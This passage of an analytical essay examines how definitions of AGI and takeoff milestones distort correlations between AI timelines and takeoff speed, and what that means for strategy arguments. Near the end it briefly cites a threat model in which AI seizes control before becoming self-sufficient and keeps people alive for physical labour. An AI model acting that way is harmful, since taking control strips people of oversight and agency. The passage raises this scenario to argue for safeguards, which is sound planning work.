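With a model, we can measure how much correlation the definitions produce. We first change only the thresholds, holding the causal inputs at their central values, then change only the causal inputs, and finally change both. Suppose that in the METR example people agree that takeoff ends when AI has automated 99% of research, but disagree about whether it starts at 80% or 95%.

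| What varies | Correlation of start date with duration | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the start threshold | −1 | −0.75 |
| Only the causal inputs, with the start at 90% | +0.91 | +1.83 |
| Both | +0.31 | +0.91 |

The covariances are more informative than the correlations. The causal inputs move the dates further, so the combined result is positive even though a correlation of −1 looks stronger than one of +0.91. The first two covariances add up to 1.08 instead of 0.91 because the inputs interact, and moving the threshold changes the dates by more years when progress is slow.

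Inputs can also interact, which is another reason to let the others vary when testing one. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer of Davidson's model objects that Davidson tests each setting with all the others at their defaults, which can mislead if the defaults are unrepresentative. The reviewer would prefer to average over the other settings' possible values and to test pairs of settings as well. METR's note averages this way when estimating the date of 99% automation. The median date is only 2034 even if research gets harder almost as quickly as Kwa thinks possible, and it passes 2036 only if the automation curve is also shallow. We would need the same analysis for takeoff durations to know which inputs link timelines to takeoff speed.

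The hard part is deciding which inputs are definitions. Davidson's effective FLOP gap affects both when AI becomes useful and when takeoff starts, as the toy case with the relabelled start showed. The AI Futures Model calculates the position of AC from coding uplift, so entering a faster doubling time changes both the pace of progress and the position of the milestone.

A safer procedure is to run the simulations once, save each path, and recalculate the dates from the saved paths for each definition. Changing the definition then can't change anything in the simulated world. The nearest survey equivalent is to ask each respondent for dates under two definitions. We can't hold a person's beliefs about causes constant, but we can see how much the same person's answer changes with the definition alone.

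### Use the date of an earlier milestone

Another test correlates the takeoff duration, B − A, with the date C of a third milestone that comes before the takeoff starts. C now measures the timeline, and it isn't used to calculate the duration. Chiolero and colleagues describe the medical version, in which researchers take a second reading soon after the first and compare the later change with the second reading.

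In the METR example, C could be the date when AI has automated 75% of research. Its correlation with the time from 90% to 99% is +0.79. If people again disagree about whether takeoff starts at 80% or 95%, the start date's correlation with the duration falls to +0.31, but the 75% date's falls only to +0.63. Disagreement about the start still makes the durations noisier, but it no longer moves the timeline in the opposite direction from the duration.

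This works only if the third milestone is defined independently. In Davidson's model, the requirements for partial automation depend on the requirement for AGI, so a stricter definition of AGI would shift them all. Survey respondents who are strict about AGI may also be strict about an earlier milestone. A score on a published benchmark index would be better, because nobody can interpret it strictly or loosely. If AI has already reached the score or is only a few months away from it, though, people will give the same or nearly the same date, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. The medical version has a similar weakness, because the second reading has its own errors, which pull the correlation towards zero.

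Using a third date doesn't remove every effect of the endpoints. If data centres fix the date of superintelligence, whatever brings the third milestone forward will probably bring AGI forward too and lengthen the takeoff. The negative correlation between the third date and takeoff length will be real in that world, even though no single cause is changing the general pace of progress.

### Use the midpoint

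Oldham's method is easy to apply here. We take the date halfway between the start and end milestones in each forecast, then correlate that date with the duration across forecasts. This treats both milestones alike, so we don't have to decide which one counts as arrival.

Two blood pressure readings measure the same quantity in the same people, so without treatment we would expect them to have the same spread. But when the length of takeoff is independent of its start date, the date of superintelligence is more uncertain than the date of AGI. For example, with standard deviations of 5 years for the AGI date and 2 years for the length of takeoff, the midpoint between the two dates has a correlation of +0.20 with the length of takeoff. Oldham's method would therefore suggest that early arrival goes with fast takeoff even when the start date and length of takeoff are unrelated.

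Chiolero and colleagues give the same warning about children's weights. The spread of weights can widen because some children grow faster than others, even if growth doesn't depend on starting weight. In Davidson's simulations, the dates of full automation cover a wider range than the dates of the 20% milestone. If their variance is also larger, Oldham's correlation is positive, but we would expect that with or without a real link.

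A negative result would be more informative. It would mean that the forecaster is less uncertain about when superintelligence will arrive than about when AGI will. This can't happen if the start date and the takeoff's duration are independent, so late starts must tend to go with short takeoffs. In a panel, however, the members could produce the same result by agreeing on a date for superintelligence and disagreeing about what AGI means, so we would have to fix the thresholds before using the method.

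### Compare speeds at the same level of capability

We can also measure takeoff speed without subtracting dates or using an endpoint. For each simulated path, we record the date when AI reaches a certain level and how fast capability is rising at that moment. If capability is rising faster on the paths that reach that level earlier, the correlation between date and speed will be negative.

Real coupling is hard to test for because speed depends on the scale. In the AI Futures Model, the same path can correctly be described as having constant speed on the Epoch Capabilities Index or as accelerating exponentially in effective compute itself.

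The choice of scale matters less if we compare paths at only one level, because changing the scale multiplies every path's speed at that level by the same factor and leaves the correlation unchanged. But this holds only if the conversion between scales is the same in every future, and for some scales it isn't. For example, forecasters disagree about how time horizons grow with effective compute, so two paths that are equally fast on the index could have time horizons growing at different rates.

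The number of years between two fixed thresholds does not have this problem. If we relabel a score on the index as the equivalent amount of effective compute, each path still crosses it on the same day. Speeds are therefore a useful check on results based on durations, but a poor substitute for durations.

Researchers who model the same process use different scales. The AI Futures Project measures progress after full automation by how much AI speeds up research, and b is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. Davidson and Houlden convert improvements into the equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel, which the AI Futures Project considers a much less natural unit. Suppose that making research twice as fast takes four times as many researchers. Each doubling of speed then corresponds to two doublings of researchers, and a b of 0.7 becomes √0.7, or about 0.84.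 Progress accelerates on both scales, but if only values below 0.7 count as "fast", fewer simulations would qualify on the second.

### What the published forecasts allow

The AI Futures Project found that feedback is strong in 35% of simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is the closest published result to one of these tests. It compares a date with b, a measure of acceleration that contains no date, and every simulation uses the same definition of a superhuman coder, so the result is hard to dismiss as a definitional artifact.

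But it covers only the early end of the range. If a tenth of the simulations reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 15% of the rest would have strong feedback, barely below the overall figure. We would still not know whether arrival in 2030 goes with a faster takeoff than arrival in 2040, which is where Kokotajlo's argument about accumulated computing power would apply. Running the simulations without the assumed link between coding and research taste would show how much of the difference depends on that link.

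The published results for Davidson's model include something like the test that changes one input at a time. Making AGI easier brings it forward and shortens takeoff, while narrowing the effective FLOP gap delays AGI and shortens takeoff. The model therefore contains a real link in each direction, and the sign of the overall correlation depends on how uncertain each input is. Epoch AI's website has a basic analysis of which settings matter most, but its summary of the 10,000 simulations gives dates and durations separately.

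| Forecast | What we can use now | What a fuller test needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Strength of feedback in all simulations and in those with a superhuman coder in 2027 | The date of every milestone in each simulation, and a run without the assumed link between coding and taste |
| Davidson's model | Results of changing one input at a time, and separate summaries of dates and durations | The date and duration from each simulation, side by side |
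| METR's simpler model | Ranges for every input, and the code | An extension beyond the automation of AI research |
| Surveys | Medians, and for AI Impacts the individual answers | Each person's date and duration under one set of definitions, with some questions asked twice |

The gaps in the first two rows would be easy to fill, because each simulation already calculates every date. Someone would only need to save the dates in one table, with a row for each simulation. Filling the gaps for the surveys would require asking new questions.

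So far, the models give some support to the claim that early arrival goes with fast takeoff for reasons other than how milestones are defined. The support is weaker than one would expect from the number of models, because the forecasters chose the inputs that produce the link. Nobody can check the link against past takeoffs, whereas Goldsmith and colleagues could check rival models of stroke recovery against data from several groups of patients.

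### Milestones that are not arbitrary

Someone could object that some milestones mark a real change and are not just labels that people can move at will. The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas throughout its model, but says that new dynamics emerge at AC and SAR, which therefore divide the path into "natural stages". As long as people do some essential part of AI research, their pace limits the whole. Once AI does all of it, better AI can produce still better AI with no human step in between. A forecaster who misplaces that point has made a factual mistake, like someone who gets the boiling point of water wrong. Davidson admits that his 20% threshold has no comparable justification.

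If everyone measured takeoff from the point where this feedback loop closes, differences in definition could no longer change its start date. People might still define superintelligence differently, since how far it must exceed the best humans is a choice. That would change their takeoff durations but not their start dates, so it wouldn't by itself create a correlation between the two, though it would create one between duration and the date of superintelligence. Lead-time bias is a similar case in which the start moves instead of the end. Death is a natural milestone, but the bias still arises because the date of diagnosis can move.

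Natural milestones don't remove the shared endpoint either. Even if AGI and superintelligence were both natural milestones, a takeoff length that was independent of the start date would still correlate positively with the end date.

The closing of the loop is a more natural milestone the more suddenly it changes the pace of research. In METR's model the loop never closes completely, yet software is typically at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035. The speed-up builds gradually as the human share of the work shrinks, with no jump at 99% or 99.9% automation. This speed-up has already begun. In August the AI Futures Project stopped using a simplification that treated present progress as if people were making it alone, because AI now speeds it up too much to ignore.

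Research taste strengthens the objection. In the AI Futures Model, AI with modest taste replaces only the weakest researchers, so improvements in its taste raise the company's average taste slowly. By SAR it has caught up with the best researcher, and from then on each improvement raises the average by its full amount. METR's model doesn't include this effect, and Kwa accepts that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient. SAR is therefore arguably a more natural milestone than AC. After AC, improvements in coding matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

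We could test the claim by plotting speed against capability for many simulations. A gradual acceleration can look like a straight line on a suitable scale, but a sudden jump in speed remains a jump on any smooth scale. If most simulations jump at SAR, it is a natural milestone in the model, and people who start their takeoffs elsewhere are missing a real change in speed. If they speed up gradually, forecasters can still choose where along the acceleration to put the milestone. In the METR example, going from 90% to 99.9% automation takes between 2.8 and 7.7 years at the starting rate of growth. Feedback from automation would shorten that, but it would presumably shorten the takeoff that follows as well, so the choice of milestone could still greatly affect the result.

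## What the definitions do to arguments about AI strategy

Governments and AI companies have to choose plans before they know how much time they have. To simplify the choice, strategists often sort possible futures into four boxes, according to whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. They then ask which box is safest and how to get there.

### OpenAI's safest box

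Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the post *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest box was short timelines with slow takeoff. He gave three reasons. Companies and governments may find it easier to coordinate if AGI comes soon. Takeoff would also probably be slower because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of chips that developers could suddenly use for AI. And a slow takeoff gives people time to learn from real systems how to make AI safe.

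Altman measured takeoff from "the initial AGI to more powerful successor systems", without precisely defining either endpoint. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and says OpenAI expects the final stages to go quickly even if the transition starts slowly. On such a path, takeoff looks faster the later we start measuring.

By December 2024, Altman expected AGI to come sooner than most people thought and to "matter much less", followed by a "long continuation" to superintelligence, as Heath reported in The Verge. This forecast combines short timelines with a slow takeoff, which OpenAI had called the safest combination. It is reassuring only if Altman had changed his mind about how AI will develop. He may instead have been using "AGI" for systems less capable than the ones "generally smarter than humans" in the 2023 post.

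### The debate over speeding up

Throughout 2023, contributors to LessWrong argued about which combination of timelines and takeoff speed was safest. Two of them set out the case for OpenAI's position without fully accepting it. They conceded that long timelines with slow takeoff would be better, but thought we might not be able to have both. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western and most of them willing to talk about the risks. Later there might be more competitors, more unused chips and less caution. They also argued that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on powerful systems and regulators can see what they are regulating. It could therefore make sense to reach AGI sooner if that made takeoff longer.

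I think the best reply is that speeding up AI may not lengthen takeoff. Building more chip factories can bring the end of takeoff forward without moving its start, which shortens takeoff. Others doubted that companies have much choice, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A commenter on Altman's post added that ChatGPT had probably shortened timelines and made coordination worse. Some safety research also takes years but doesn't require powerful AI, so the time before takeoff is valuable too.

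One contributor agreed with Altman about which combination of timelines and takeoff speed is safest, but still wanted to slow down because takeoff had "already begun". OpenAI's post puts the start of takeoff at AGI, which was still to come. The two favoured opposite policies partly because they defined the start of takeoff differently.

Under two other guesses from the debate, whether a six-month pause helps safety research depends on whether takeoff has begun. One commenter estimated that the pause would lose about three months later on, because hardware would keep improving and AI would then advance faster. Another thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research as time before it. If takeoff has not begun, the pause gains six months worth 1 each and loses three months worth 10 each, so it gains 6 and loses 30. If takeoff has begun, every month is worth 10,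 so the pause gains 60 and loses 30.

Nothing about AI differs between the two calculations. To avoid the problem, we can value each month by what researchers could do with the AI available in it. However the months are labeled, the pause is worthwhile if the later ones are less than twice as valuable as the present ones.

### One trajectory in three boxes

Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2028, 50% in mid-2029 and all of them at the start of 2031, and reaches superintelligence a year later. This is roughly in line with Davidson's forecast, though the dates and the 50% point are invented. We can call a timeline short if the start milestone comes before 2030, and a takeoff slow if it lasts more than three years.

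| Start milestone | Date | Time to superintelligence | Box | Advice that tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | Start of 2028 | 4 years | Short, slow | Release systems gradually and learn from them |
| 50% of tasks | Mid-2029 | 2.5 years | Short, fast | Do safety work that AI companies can use at once |
| 100% of tasks | Start of 2031 | 1 year | Long, fast | Train researchers and build institutions before takeoff |

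Because a later start means a shorter takeoff, moving the start later can change the same future's classification from "short, slow" to "long, fast". In between, it can fall into at most one of the other two boxes, either "short, fast" or "long, slow", depending on the cut-offs.

The first row gives a short timeline and a slow takeoff, the combination OpenAI preferred. The last row gives a long timeline and a fast takeoff. One participant in the 2023 debate tentatively preferred that combination, because a long timeline leaves more time to solve the technical problem and a fast takeoff leaves less time for commercial pressure to push unsafe models into use. Since both rows describe the same trajectory, each could see it as the future they preferred.

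If the advice in the table depends only on the label, it can't all be right, because researchers have the same systems to study in every row. An early essay from the Global Priorities Project suggested that a slow takeoff could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work on securing a good outcome as people had done before. On this trajectory, any such surge would depend on what people see AI doing between 2028 and 2031, and it would be no smaller if they called those years the run-up to takeoff.

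### Treating a correlation as a lever

A planner can make a worse mistake by treating a survey's correlation between timelines and takeoff speed as a way to control takeoff. On the straight path of 1 OOM a year, with superintelligence at 8 OOMs, panel members whose mild definition puts AGI at 2 OOMs forecast AGI in year 2 and a 6-year takeoff. Members whose strict definition puts AGI at 4 OOMs forecast AGI in year 4 and a 4-year takeoff.

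If a planner who uses the strict definition doubles the growth rate, AGI arrives in year 2 and superintelligence in year 4, so takeoff lasts 2 years. The planner might have concluded that bringing AGI forward to year 2 would lengthen takeoff to 6 years.

Even a real correlation may not justify such a plan, because learning that AGI is near is different from bringing it nearer. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that short timelines can go with softer takeoffs, but that shortening them by investing more will probably make takeoff faster. Ward's argument that a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner doesn't support the plan either, because it doesn't show that hurrying AGI makes takeoff gradual.

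### Short timelines to what?

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, Ajeya Cotra writes that a decade earlier people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who are fairly relaxed about extinction may expect it within five years, or think it arrived two months ago. She suspects that many of them have very short timelines to AGI but very long timelines to AI transforming the world, which means they expect a very slow takeoff.

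Cotra compares three views of what happens after AI automates all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the factories and machines it depends on, so the same change takes years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or merely to avoid the stagnation that would otherwise occur. Whether a country with a six-month lead could dominate all the others depends heavily on which view is right.

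Part of this disagreement could come from how people define "AGI", as Cotra acknowledges in a footnote about milder definitions. To see how much, suppose a worried forecaster expects AI to automate all intellectual work in 2030 and transform the world by 2033. A sceptic who uses a mild definition says AGI arrived in 2026 and expects a transformed world in 2076. If asked, the sceptic would put the automation of all intellectual work in 2041.

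| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic, mild AGI | Sceptic, strict AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2030 | 2026 | 2041 |
| Transformed world | 2033 | 2076 | 2076 |
| Time between them | 3 years | 50 years | 35 years |

Under the mild definition of AGI, the sceptic seems to have a shorter timeline than the worried forecaster and a takeoff 47 years longer. Under the strict definition, the sceptic's timeline is 11 years longer and the takeoff is 32 years longer. Changing the definition moves 15 years of the disagreement from takeoff to timeline, but the two still disagree by 43 years about when the world will be transformed, however AGI is defined.

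Real disagreements seem to be like this too. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, Cotra described a disagreement about the trajectory and left AGI out of the comparison. She said many people expect the next 25 or 50 years to resemble the last, whereas she sees a good chance that by 2050 the world will have changed as much as it has since people were hunter-gatherers.

People still disagree about timelines when the milestone is concrete. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes using as the milestone a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who say we already have AGI to find that absurd. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* grew out of a Twitter dispute between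 people who agreed on the milestone but not on its date. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly calls for closer study of the step from automated AI research to a world of science-fiction technology.

### Intervals that fit a decision

People almost never measure timelines by the actions they could take or the chances they will have to intervene, *Enough about AI timelines* complains. One way to do so is to begin with a decision and ask which two dates matter to it. The first is when a warning sign appears, such as a named dangerous capability. The second is when a response must be ready. If we subtract the time needed to prepare the response from the interval between them, we get the slack:

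slack = (deadline − warning date) − preparation time

Suppose legislators want the power to halt training runs before AI can do all AI research without people. They plan to act when AI does half of that research, and passing a law takes 18 months.

| Pace of progress | Warning sign | Deadline | Slack if they wait for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as expected | Year 4 | Year 8 | 2.5 years |
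| As expected | Year 2 | Year 4 | 6 months |
| Twice as fast as expected | Year 1 | Year 2 | −6 months |

If the legislators wait, they finish in time at the expected pace but not if progress is twice as fast. Starting now lets them finish in time in all three cases. Calling either milestone "AGI" would not change any of these numbers. The real correlation between early arrival and rapid progress does matter, because an earlier warning would also leave less time to act. The legislators therefore need to know the chance of getting less than 18 months of warning, which they could not learn from a median of two years.

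The clock also starts only when someone notices the warning sign and accepts what it means. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* links a possible field-wide slowdown to the approach of self-improving AI, and progress towards such AI is at least partly measurable. In September 2026, a few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026). People can judge that proposal without deciding whether Astra is AGI.

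Different decisions need different milestones. Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, suggests naming the milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as fully automated AI research if the concern is runaway acceleration, or AI as adaptable as people if the concern is permanent mass unemployment. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes what the world would probably look like if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027. A leading American company would probably get there first, and most industries outside software would have changed little, so a planner would know whom to talk to.

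Toby Ord's milestone is AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science. He treats its arrival as the deadline for solving alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Wiblin gives Ord's median as 2038, though Ord can't rule out its arrival within the next nine months.

A milestone that suits one decision can come dangerously late for another. Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, is a natural deadline for preventing extinction, because AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon shut down too. But she points out on Planned Obsolescence that AI might seize control earlier and keep people alive to do the physical work. Safeguards against a takeover therefore need to be in place before AI is self-sufficient. She also expects a period in which nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are, so the milestone could pass without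 a clear date.

### When a broad label is enough

Specific milestones have drawbacks. A planner who watches only for automated AI research may miss a danger from another source, and few voters or ministers will keep track of forecasts for a dozen different milestones. The term "AGI" at least conveys that much more capable and general systems may be coming.

Toner accepts that the term "AGI" once worked well for this purpose. She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and when AI was far from all of them, it didn't matter which one someone meant. She objects to the term now because today's AI is past some definitions and well short of others. She still finds "superintelligence" useful because it is further off, although one of her readers already sees its meaning starting to shift.

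*Monday AI Radar 18* still calls AGI "a useful anchoring concept" despite the drift in its meaning. It cites Benjamin Todd, who collected four of the most useful definitions and concluded that the AI of the time met none of them, so people could rely on his conclusion without choosing a definition. In a paper about the potential benefits of superintelligence, Bostrom declines to define AGI or superintelligence because his considerations don't depend on where the threshold is set.

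We can check any argument about strategy by replacing "AGI" with a mild definition and then with a strict one. Ord advises governments to prepare for AI that arrives early while also starting on treaties and institutions that take many years. This advice holds under both definitions because it doesn't depend on when each milestone arrives. The argument for OpenAI's safest box fails the check on the trajectory in the table, because the mild definition puts that trajectory in the safest box and the strict one puts it in the opposite corner.
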